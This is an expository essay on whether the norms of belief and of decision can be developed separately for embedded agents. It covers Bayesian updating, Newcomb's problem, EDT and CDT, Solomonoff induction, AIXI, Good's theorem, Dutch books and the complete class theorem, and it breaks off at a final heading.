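# Belief and decision in embedded agents: whether their norms can be developed separately

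## The question and the two pictures of an agent

An embedded agent, such as a person or a robot, is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Formal epistemology covers what an agent should believe given its evidence, and decision theory covers what it should do given its beliefs and wants. Textbooks usually put belief first and choice second, but researchers disagree about whether that order suits an embedded agent. Some think theorists can work out the rules for belief without the rules for choice, and add those later. Others think the agent's decision procedure has to work inside or alongside whatever forms its beliefs.

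### Credences, utilities and policies

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Most Bayesians accept two core norms for credences, Probabilism and the Principle of Conditionalization (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). Probabilism requires that an agent's credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities are never negative and sum to 1. Conditionalization requires the agent to update by replacing its old credences with credences conditional on what it has observed. The agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility that the observation excludes, and multiplies its remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

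Suppose a walker has the following credences about the morning sky and the afternoon's weather.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Dark sky | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Clear sky | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Before she looks out of the window, her credence in rain is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. She then sees that the sky is dark, so she sets the clear-sky row to zero and divides the dark-sky row by 0.40, which raises her credence in rain to 0.60. A clear sky would have lowered it to 0.10.

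To decide whether to take an umbrella, she also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a soaking 0, and a walk with an umbrella 6 in any weather. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a similar example in its decision table.) The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. Under a dark sky, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 6, so she takes the umbrella. Under a clear sky, going without it has an expected utility of 9, so she leaves it at home.

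She could also have chosen a policy before looking. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, and with two observations and two actions she has four to choose from. Always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, and never taking it 7. Taking it only under a dark sky gives 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8, and taking it only under a clear sky gives 5.2. The best policy prescribes the same actions she would choose if she updated first and then decided.

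The walker did not need her utilities to raise her credence in rain from 0.30 to 0.60. Someone who enjoyed getting soaked would have reached the same number. One could therefore divide her into two parts. The first is a self-contained epistemic core, a system that turns evidence into credences without reference to the agent's goals or choices. The second is a separate decision system that combines those credences with the utilities to pick an act. The division causes no problems here, but the example is an easy one. The rain does not depend on what she believes about it, nobody has predicted what she will do, and the calculations are short enough to finish before she goes out.

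### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

Prediction alone is enough to create a problem. Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) describes a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. The agent faces a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box holding either a million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has already made its prediction, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this. The payoffs in dollars are:

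| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The lower row is better by a thousand dollars in each column, which is an argument for taking both boxes. But an agent who takes only one box can be nearly sure of finding the million in it, which is an argument for taking one. Philosophers have built a decision theory around each argument.

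Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. Where $S_i$ are the possible states of the world and $u$ is utility, the value of an act $A$ is

$$V(A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,u(A\wedge S_i).$$

If the agent thinks the prediction is 99% likely to be right whichever way it chooses, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box as long as the being's reliability is above 50.05%.

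Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, treating the act as an intervention. David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it, uses what Lewis called dependency hypotheses. Each such hypothesis $K_i$ is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts, and

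$$U(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,u(A\wedge K_i).$$

The agent's act cannot change what is already in the box. The agent therefore uses the same credence that the million is there when calculating the expected value of each option. Whatever that credence is, taking both boxes has an expected value exactly a thousand dollars higher than taking one.

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that this is an unusual problem that rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some of them add that a rational person could have good reason to cultivate in advance a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box would be irrational.

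The two formulas also take different inputs. An agent that follows EDT needs credences conditional on its own acts, while one that follows CDT needs credences about causal dependence. Someone building the epistemic core first would have to know which kind to supply, or supply both. A rich enough set of credences might include both, so the dispute between EDT and CDT does not by itself rule out a separate core. But the builder still has to consider which credences the decision system will need.

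### Cartesian and embedded agents

In some models, an agent stands outside its world and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast this agent with an embedded one. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and acts on only with the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is in Alexei's position. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

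Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. These properties are connected. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel is. If one of two identical copies has to decide whether to cooperate with the other, its choice is excellent evidence of what the other will do but has no effect on it. The agent therefore faces Newcomb's problem even though no mysterious predictor is involved.

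Both parts of the walker's reasoning become harder when she is part of the world she is reasoning about. Updating works by ruling out possibilities, but Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store even one exact description of it. Every possibility she considers is therefore at least slightly wrong, and evidence could eventually rule out any of them. Choosing works by comparing acts, but which act Emmy performs is itself a fact about the environment. She will perform only one, so she has to construct what the others would have led to, whereas Alexei can treat his game as a function from button presses to pictures and compare its outputs.

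*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes this last difference formally exact. It distinguishes a model of the environment, which takes actions as inputs and predicts observations, from a joint model, which predicts the whole stream of actions and observations together and takes no outside input. A Cartesian agent can feed different actions into its model of the environment and compare the results. Because a joint model doesn't take actions as inputs, an agent using one to predict the results of another action has to either condition on that action, as EDT does, or alter the model, which requires a rule for altering it.

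### Garrabrant's two claims

In February 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who later co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, published a post called *Knowledge is Freedom* on the internet forum LessWrong. It defined knowledge in terms of the policies available to an agent. A reader asked why anyone should want to define knowledge using decision theory, and Garrabrant replied in part that decision theory has to come before epistemology or at the same time. When pressed on what he meant, he separated two claims.

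He first claims that an agent should have its decision system "interacting with, or inside its epistemic system in some way". He rejects the picture of an agent with a self-contained epistemic system at its core and a decision system that acts on the results.

Read loosely, this claim would be hard to deny. The walker chose to look out of the window, so her decisions influenced what she came to believe. A defender of the self-contained core can accept that. Alexei, too, may press a button just to find out which game he is playing. But in Demski and Garrabrant's description, he never chooses an action in order to change the way he thinks. So the claim is interesting only if decisions also influence how the agent handles its evidence, or which credences it ends up with given the same evidence.

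Garrabrant's second claim is about research. He wrote that people are confused about decision theory and about naturalized world models, which are hypotheses about the world that include the agent as a physical part. He suspects that researchers can make progress by giving up the "epistemics first, decision second" view and working on both at once. He doesn't claim that nothing else will work. But he comes a little closer to that claim in the post, where he suspects that naturalized world models have been hard to understand because people have tried to understand them on their own.

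The same thread contains five arguments for putting decision theory first or alongside:

- In a world where magic works only for those who believe they can use it, an agent should believe that it can, and Garrabrant holds that it cannot get there unless decision theory comes before epistemology.
- An agent that has a proof of what it will do before it decides can fall into spurious counterfactuals, which are worthless conclusions about what its other options would bring.
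- The justification for forming beliefs in one way rather than another should come from decision theory, as in the complete class theorems, which show, roughly, that a decision rule that no other rule beats across the board acts as if it had a prior.
- In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe on waking when one cannot tell whether one has woken before, the right response is to drop the word "belief" and ask which bets to take.
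- An agent must at some point think about how to choose what to think about, and this requires its decision system to influence its epistemic system.

Each of these five points takes up only a sentence or two in a comment thread, and none is a worked-out argument. Garrabrant described himself in the thread as confused about decision theory. The commenter cousin_it found two of the points strong, the one about proofs and the one about choosing what to think about, but said the appeals to justification and to Sleeping Beauty just sounded like updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, without first updating on its observations. The complaint is at least partly fair, because someone who does not already accept UDT may see no reason to replace questions about belief with questions about bets.

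### Three senses of "separate"

The five arguments bear on different questions, because "separate" can mean three things. Belief and choice are separate in justification if one can defend the norms of belief without relying on norms of choice. They are separate in design if the agent has two modules, an epistemic core that works without reference to goals or choices and a decision system that uses the core's results. They are separate in order of research if theorists can finish a theory of belief before they have a theory of choice. Garrabrant moved between all three senses. When another commenter asked, he agreed that he meant the normative theory of decision comes before the normative theory of belief, which is a point about justification. He then made one claim about design and one about order of research.

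The three need not all hold or all fail together, as the most familiar theory in the field shows. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, they fix a unique probability function, which we can read as the agent's credences. Anyone who takes this to be the reason for having probabilistic credences is justifying a norm of belief by appeal to choice. Yet in Savage's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory explains, beliefs are about states of the world and desires are about outcomes, and the two are kept separate. An engineer who accepts Savage's argument can still give the walker one module for her beliefs about the weather and another for her tastes.

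The reverse combination is also possible, where an agent's design mixes belief and decision but the justification of its norms does not. Some philosophers defend norms of belief by the purely epistemic value of the beliefs, such as their closeness to the truth, without appeal to what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) points out that even these arguments apply a norm from decision theory, for example that one should not pick an option that is worse than some other option in every possible state. They therefore make norms of belief independent of the agent's practical goals, but not of every norm of choice. Suppose an agent's norms of belief are defended in this way, but the agent has little time to think. Its decision system might pick the next calculation by how much is at stake, so its goals would affect which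 credences it has time to work out. The standard for those credences would still be accuracy.

The order of research is also a separate question from the design of the agent. UDT is a theory of choice, but Demski and Garrabrant observe that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation that may arise. A realistic embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so work on UDT leads directly to the question of how such an agent models the world. They therefore treat decision theory and embedded world models as parts of one subject. Someone could agree that the two should be studied together and still conclude that the best agent has two modules.

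*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The guarantee that their predictions converge to the truth comes from older mathematics of Bayesian prediction, which needs no theory of choice. But this guarantee assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the process that produces its experience. The agent's own choices are part of that process, so one cannot check the assumption without knowing how the agent chooses.

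Garrabrant later tried the opposite order of research, starting with choice. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) take an agent's free choice among options as the basic notion and derive what the agent can observe from the options it has. An agent that cannot see the weather has two options, to carry an umbrella or not. An agent that can see it has two more, to carry the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine, and its ability to observe the rain consists in having those conditional options. The framework does not cover what the agent ought to do with its options, so although it starts with choice, it does not make a norm of belief depend on a norm of choice.

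## How a self-contained epistemic core works

The more common design starts with belief. The epistemic core takes in observations and outputs credences over hypotheses, and a decision rule combines these credences with utilities to select an act. Savage's theory has this structure for a single choice, and AIXI has it for a lifetime of choices.

### Savage's states, acts and outcomes

In Savage's scheme, states are the features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control. Outcomes are the good or bad things that may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. For the walker, leaving the umbrella at home is the function that assigns a soaking to rain and a dry walk to no rain. The expected utility of an act $f$ is

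$$U(f)=\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)).$$

Here $P(s_i)$ is the agent's credence in the state $s_i$, $f(s_i)$ is the outcome of the act in that state, and $u$ is the utility of that outcome. Updating changes $P$ but not $u$. The core supplies $P$, the decision system supplies $u$, and only this formula combines them.

Two of Savage's axioms preserve the division. The first requires that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent would rather stake it on. Someone who would rather bet a dollar on rain than on snow should feel the same about a thousand dollars. The second requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that outcomes must therefore be described in detail. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" must count as different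 outcomes.

The formula also uses the same $P(s_i)$ for every act, so the states have to be probabilistically independent of the acts. The same entry gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long the smoker will live depends on the decision, so Savage would instead need states that describe how the smoker's body reacts to smoking. Whoever chooses the states therefore has to know the acts first. Belief depends mildly on choice here, since the acts affect which credences the core has to supply but not their values.

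### Solomonoff induction

Savage's scheme leaves open which credences an agent should start with. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer for an agent that sees a sequence of symbols and has to predict the next one. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the probability distributions over sequences that a computer could calculate. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has an initial weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it on some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of the hypotheses is the Solomonoff mixture,

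$$\xi(x_{1:t})=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_{1:t}),$$

where $x_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ symbols and $\nu(x_{1:t})$ for the probability of those symbols according to $\nu$. To predict the next symbol, the agent divides the mixture's value for the longer sequence by its value for the sequence so far. This gives the same result as updating the weights and then averaging the hypotheses' predictions.

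Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses, a fair coin with a program of 2 bits and "always 1" with a program of 3 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the agent's credence in "always 1" is 1/3. It then sees four 1s in a row. This has probability 1/16 under the fair coin, so the fair coin's weight falls to 1/64, while the weight of "always 1" stays at 1/8. The credence in "always 1" rises to 8/9, and the probability of another 1 is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.94.

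Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of such predictions is finite. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that really generates the sequence. If $\mu$ is among the hypotheses, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_a\big(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols $a$, $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step $t$, and $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over sequences that $\mu$ generates. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) derives a bound of this kind in two steps. The mixture is a sum that includes the true distribution, so it gives every sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability. On a logarithmic scale, the mixture's probability is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits below the true one, however long the sequence is. The total expected error is at most $\ln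 2$ times this shortfall.

If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, the total squared error over an unlimited future is at most 693. The expected number of steps with a squared error above 0.01 is then less than 69,300. Because the total is finite, the predictions converge on the true probabilities with probability 1.

### AIXI

AIXI applies the same idea to an agent that acts. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) models the agent and the environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

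Hutter starts with an agent that already knows the true probabilities $\mu$ of its environment. Standard sequential decision theory specifies the best actions for such an agent. Hutter then replaces $\mu$ by a version of Solomonoff's mixture that takes actions as inputs. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter, this mixture is

$$\xi^{AI}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_i w_i\,\nu^i(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

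Each $\nu^i$ is a possible environment and $w_i$ is its weight, which is larger for simpler environments. The expression $\nu^i(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that this environment would produce the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent took the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so the mixture assigns them no probabilities.

A separate search uses these predictions to choose the next action:

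$$a^*_{t+1}=\arg\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\xi^{AI}(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{i=t+1}^{m}r_i.$$

Here $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life and $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$. The sums run over all the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum represents the agent taking the best action available at that point. The operator $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest expected total reward.

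Suppose AIXI has two cycles left and can press a blue or a red button in each. Blue always gives a reward of 0.6. Only two environments still fit AIXI's experience, and they have equal weight. Red gives 1 every time in one of them and 0 in the other. Pressing blue twice yields 1.2. Pressing red first has an expected reward of only 0.5, but it reveals which environment is real. AIXI can then press red again for 1 or switch to blue for 0.6, which averages 0.8. The total is 1.3, so the search selects red. AIXI explores without any change to how it forms beliefs.

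### The case for keeping goals out of belief

One advantage of this design is that the same beliefs serve any goal. Suppose that at each step an agent makes a choice and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, which depends on the choice and on the next symbol. Let $L_\mu$ be the total expected loss of an agent that knows the true probabilities, and $L_\xi$ that of an agent that relies on Solomonoff's mixture. Hutter shows that for every such loss function

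$$\sqrt{L_\xi}\le\sqrt{L_\mu}+\sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2}.$$

If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe and an agent that knows it would still lose one million, an agent that has to learn it loses at most about 7.6% more. The mixture's definition doesn't involve the loss function, so a farmer who fears frost and a skater who hopes for it can use the same predictor with the same guarantee.

The guarantee assumes that the agent's choices do not affect the sequence. When they do, prediction results cover only the actions the agent takes. If it never presses the red button, it may stay wrong forever about what the button does. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed as an open question whether the optimality results for prediction carry over to AIXI.

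Keeping goals out of belief also blocks wishful thinking. Suppose the walker enjoys anticipating a dry walk, so that being certain of one is worth 3 to her whether or not it rains. The sky is dark, her credence in rain is 0.60, and taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6. If she made herself certain that it would stay dry, she would leave the umbrella at home. By her present credences, the walk would then be worth 4 and the anticipation 3, for a total of 7. A decision system that could set her credences would therefore correctly maximize expected utility by making her certain of dry weather.

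Wishful thinking causes trouble when another decision depends on the same credence. Suppose the walker's skylight is open. Closing it would lower her utility by 1, and rain coming through it would lower it by 20. With a credence of 0.60 in rain, she would close it, because the expected loss from leaving it open is 12. If she is certain of dry weather, she leaves it open. Over both decisions, the walker who follows her evidence expects 6 − 1 = 5, while the wishful walker's expected utility, judged by the same evidence, is 7 − 12 = −5. A decision system that had foreseen the skylight would have left her credence alone, but an agent can rarely list in advance all the decisions that will depend on a belief. A core without access to utilities returns 0.60 whichever decisions depend on it.

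This is a strong argument against letting an agent choose credences because they are pleasant, but it doesn't apply to letting goals determine which calculation to do first. If nothing else ever depended on the belief, the wishful walker would gain from holding it. Someone who still objects to her belief is appealing to a norm that beliefs should fit the evidence, not to expected utility.

### Good's theorem

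In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free evidence never lowers expected utility. Under those conditions, the decision system need not keep free evidence out of the core for the sake of the agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) draws attention to another forerunner from 1931.

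Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof. Let $p$ range over the possible results of an observation, $h$ over the events that determine the payoffs, and $a$ over the available acts, where $a(h)$ is the payoff of $a$ in $h$. Then

$$\sum_p\max_a\sum_h P(h\wedge p)\,a(h)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_h P(h)\,a(h).$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it observes first and picks the best act for each result. The right side is its expected utility if it picks one act for all results. The left side is at least as large, because the agent could pick that same act after every result. For the walker with her original utilities, the left side is 7.8, from her best policy, and the right side is 7, from never taking the umbrella.

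The theorem has several conditions:

- The observation costs nothing, in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Making the observation does not affect the events on which the payoffs depend.
- The possible results exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent learns exactly which one is true.
- The agent updates by conditionalization and then maximizes expected utility, and it knows in advance that it will.
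- The states are independent of the acts, as they are not in Newcomb's problem.
- The agent's prior is proper and countably additive, which means that its probabilities sum to 1 even over infinitely many possibilities.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the last two conditions and cite work showing how the guarantee can fail. In 1971, for example, Hirshleifer showed that gathering information can leave people worse off because of how others react. Wishful thinking also undermines the guarantee. If the walker ignored dark skies and kept her credence in rain at 0.30, she would leave the umbrella at home whatever she saw, and looking would gain her nothing.

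Ahmed and Salow's counterexample involves a less obvious failure. The hand of an unmarked clock can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one step. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her credence in "even" rises to 2/3, although the true number is odd. She then pays 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is even, and loses. When the number is even, she likewise buys a losing bet on odd, so she can foresee that looking will cost her 60 cents. Without looking, she would have turned down both bets.

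The possible results overlap here, so she does not learn exactly which one she has received. Some philosophers deny that evidence can work like this, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that the matter is not obvious. The problem cannot arise for AIXI, which reads exact symbols from a tape, but it could arise for an agent with imprecise physical sensors.

When the conditions of Good's theorem hold, the decision system has one less reason to interfere with the core. An agent may still use its goals to decide which evidence is worth the resources needed to gather it.

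### Sterkenburg's criticism of Solomonoff induction

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that Solomonoff's theory establishes much less than a solution to the problem of induction, though some researchers regard it as one. His main objection extends Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always adding a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence too, by running the predictor and picking the less likely symbol. The predictor never learns the sequence, so no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. Solomonoff's mixture does so only because it is not computable.

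Leonid Levin later widened the class of hypotheses to include those that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. The mixture itself belongs to this wider class. But its predictions are ratios of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg shows that a computer cannot approximate these ratios from below. Its estimates can converge on the right value, but with no assurance that the next will be better than the last. Anyone who uses them has to stop at some point, and if a computable rule decides when, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

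Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much an approximation can cost. Suppose a predictor's expected logarithmic loss, averaged over the mixture, exceeds the mixture's own by at most $\eta$ bits in total. In an environment $\mu$ its total squared error is then at most of the order of

$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)},$$

and for infinitely many environments some such predictor does reach an error of this order. With $\eta$ at a thousandth of a bit and $K(\mu)$ at 50 bits, the second term is about a trillion. An approximation can go wrong only after some opening sequence that the mixture treats as very improbable, which hardly affects its average performance, and yet there may be an environment that always begins in that way. Averaged over environments by their prior weights, the extra error is only of the order of $\eta$. Together with Putnam's argument, Li and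 Teng's bound implies that for any computable predictor the excess loss grows without limit. If it stayed finite, the predictor would have a finite total error on the very sequence built to defeat it.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The predictions would converge under any weights, as long as every hypothesis has a positive one. Hutter argued in 2007 that weights based on complexity are still the best choice, since no other reasonable computable weights improve the error bound by more than a constant. But the size of such constants depends on the choice of universal computer. Sterkenburg replies that changing the computer can change the complexity of any particular sequence by any amount.

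Solomonoff suggested that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that, for a suitable choice of universal computer, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it, so the advice doesn't rule out any computable predictor. Every practical learning method needs assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

These objections show limits on how good a core can be, but they don't settle whether it can be separate. They do weaken the claim that the same beliefs serve any goal. Any core we can build will predict some environments badly, and a designer who knows the agent's goals would want the errors to fall where they do least harm. Relatedly, Li and Teng recommend extra training data for "important but underrepresented" families of tasks.

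### What the design assumes

The separated design needs five assumptions, all of which hold for Alexei and his video game.

- Beliefs do not affect what they are about. Savage's states are beyond the agent's control, and AIXI's environment cannot read the agent's work tape, so a credence can affect the world only through the actions it leads to. A patient whose confidence speeds up recovery does not fit this assumption.
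- The agent's own act is not something it predicts. Savage's formula contains credences in states but none in acts, and AIXI's mixture treats actions as inputs, although other versions of AIXI do predict their own actions.
- Thinking is free. Hutter assumes unlimited computing power when defining AIXI. He also describes a limited version that considers programs of up to $l$ bits and gives each one time $t$ per cycle, but its computation time is of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times $t$.
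- The input channel is given. AIXI does not have to work out which physical events are its observations or whether the channel will survive, and so it overlooks the possibility of its own destruction.
- Each observation matters only where the agent makes it. After a dark sky, the walker can ignore what she would have done under a clear one. This would be a mistake if someone had predicted her whole policy and rewarded her under a dark sky for what she would have done under a clear one.

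## Whether probabilities can be justified and identified without choices

An agent with a separate epistemic core uses its credences and utilities to make a choice. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that the usual justifications of expected utility theory instead start with an agent's preferences among acts and derive its credences and utilities from them. If no other justification is available, the norms of belief depend on norms of choice. Also, if an agent's preferences are our only guide to its credences, and several sets of credences fit the same preferences, it is unclear what would make one set the agent's own.

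### Dutch books

The best-known argument for probabilistic credences uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", where he mentions it only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by it.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. If she pays 51 cents for a one-dollar bet on each, she spends $1.02 and gets back exactly $1. If her credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could profit by buying the two bets from her instead.

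The argument relies on two premises about prices, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states exactly. The first is that an agent with credence $p$ in a proposition ought to pay $pS$ for a bet that pays $S$ if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The second, called the package principle, is that an agent who ought to pay $x$ for one bet and $y$ for another ought to pay $x+y$ for the two together.

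Suppose rain and snow can't both occur, and someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.6 in "rain or snow". She pays 60 cents for a bet on "rain or snow" and sells separate bets on rain and on snow for 30 and 20 cents. The payouts cancel, so she loses 10 cents. But Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objects that if she cares about the net result of all her transactions, it isn't clear why she should make all three.

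The premise about single bets also has problems. Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that these arguments assume that credences match betting. Schwarz points out that the match fails when placing the bet would make the proposition false. Someone may be almost certain that she won't bet today, but she should not pay 99 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if she doesn't. Embedded agents can face such cases because their bets are events in the world they are betting on.

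Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, once tried to base as much of decision theory as possible on arguments of this kind. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, he defined the probability of a proposition as the value to the agent of a bet that pays a dollar if the proposition is true. He then showed that an agent that nobody can exploit must obey the laws of probability and maximize expected utility. Later, in *Complete Class* (2018), he called the argument unsatisfying because belief is not the same as willingness to bet, and because an agent that cares about consequences has no reason to make its real decisions fit a hypothetical game with a bookmaker.

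Demski agrees with the many philosophers who think a Dutch book only illustrates an inconsistency. The woman with the weather bets puts two different prices on the same payouts, which is odd even if no bookmaker exists. On this reading, the argument doesn't depend on the threat of losing money. But the inconsistency is still in how she values bets, so a separatist, who wants to defend norms of belief without relying on norms of choice, needs a different argument.

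### The complete class theorem

Demski prefers the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, and every outcome has a utility. Each policy then has an expected utility in each world. A policy is admissible if no available alternative does better in some world and at least as well in all the others. According to the theorem, every admissible policy maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the worlds.

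Demski's example has two worlds and three acts, whose utilities in the two worlds are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other acts dominates (2, 2), since each is worth only 1 in one of the worlds. But no credences make (2, 2) the best act. If the first world has probability $p$, the act worth (1, 10) has an expected utility of $10-9p$ and the act worth (10, 1) has $1+9p$. The larger of these is always at least 5.5, while the expected utility of (2, 2) is always 2.

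This apparent counterexample fails if the agent can toss a coin. An even mix of (1, 10) and (10, 1) is worth 5.5 in both worlds, so it beats (2, 2) in each, and (2, 2) is not admissible. The general proof uses the same idea.

1. Treat each policy as a point with one coordinate for each world. By mixing two policies, the agent can reach any point on the line between them. The available points therefore form a convex set, which means that it contains every line between two of its points. In the example, this set is a triangle.
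2. Take an admissible policy $v$, and consider all the points that would be improvements on it, available or not. They form a convex set too. Since $v$ is admissible, none of them is available.
3. A flat surface can always separate two convex sets that have no point in common. There are therefore weights $w_i$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that
$$\sum_i w_i s_i\;\le\;c\;\le\;\sum_i w_i q_i$$
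for every available point $s$ and every improvement $q$. Some improvements lie as close to $v$ as we like, and $v$ is itself available, so the weighted sum for $v$ is exactly $c$.
4. None of the weights is negative. If $w_i$ were negative, we could raise $v$ far enough in world $i$ to get an improvement with a weighted sum below $c$.
5. Divide the weights by their total. They now sum to 1, so they are probabilities, and no available policy has a higher expected utility under them than $v$.

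In the example, the separating line runs through (1, 10) and (10, 1), where the coordinates add up to 11. Its weights are equal, so each world gets a probability of 1/2. The converse is easier to prove. If a policy maximizes expected utility under probabilities that are all positive, no available policy improves on it, because an improvement would have higher expected utility.

The theorem doesn't need a bookmaker, but it uses probabilities at the start. Each world may give each observation some chance, and the agent mixes policies by tossing coins. Demski removes the first kind by counting errors of observation as part of the world. Two worlds where it is zero degrees are then different if the thermometer shows zero in one and one degree in the other. He only sketches a similar argument for coins, which splits each world according to how they land.

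It is less clear that the weights are beliefs. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the second world is real and still picks the act worth (10, 1). Its expected value by her own credences is 1.09, while another available act has an expected value of 9.91. Her choice is admissible, so the theorem supplies probabilities under which it is optimal, but these are not her credences. Demski himself observes that the proof does not assume that the agent is uncertain which world is real. If the coordinates stand for people instead of worlds, the same proof yields weights for each person's utility in a group decision. This is close to a result that John Harsanyi used to defend utilitarianism.

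The theorem also permits many choices. Going out unprotected under a dark sky, for example, becomes admissible if we add a world in which doing so wins a fortune. The theorem also supports CDT over EDT in Newcomb's problem. If the two worlds are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes is better in each, so taking one box is inadmissible. A defender of EDT will reply that this comparison is legitimate only when the worlds don't depend on the act. Justifying credences in this way therefore already requires a view about choice.

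### What reflective stability adds

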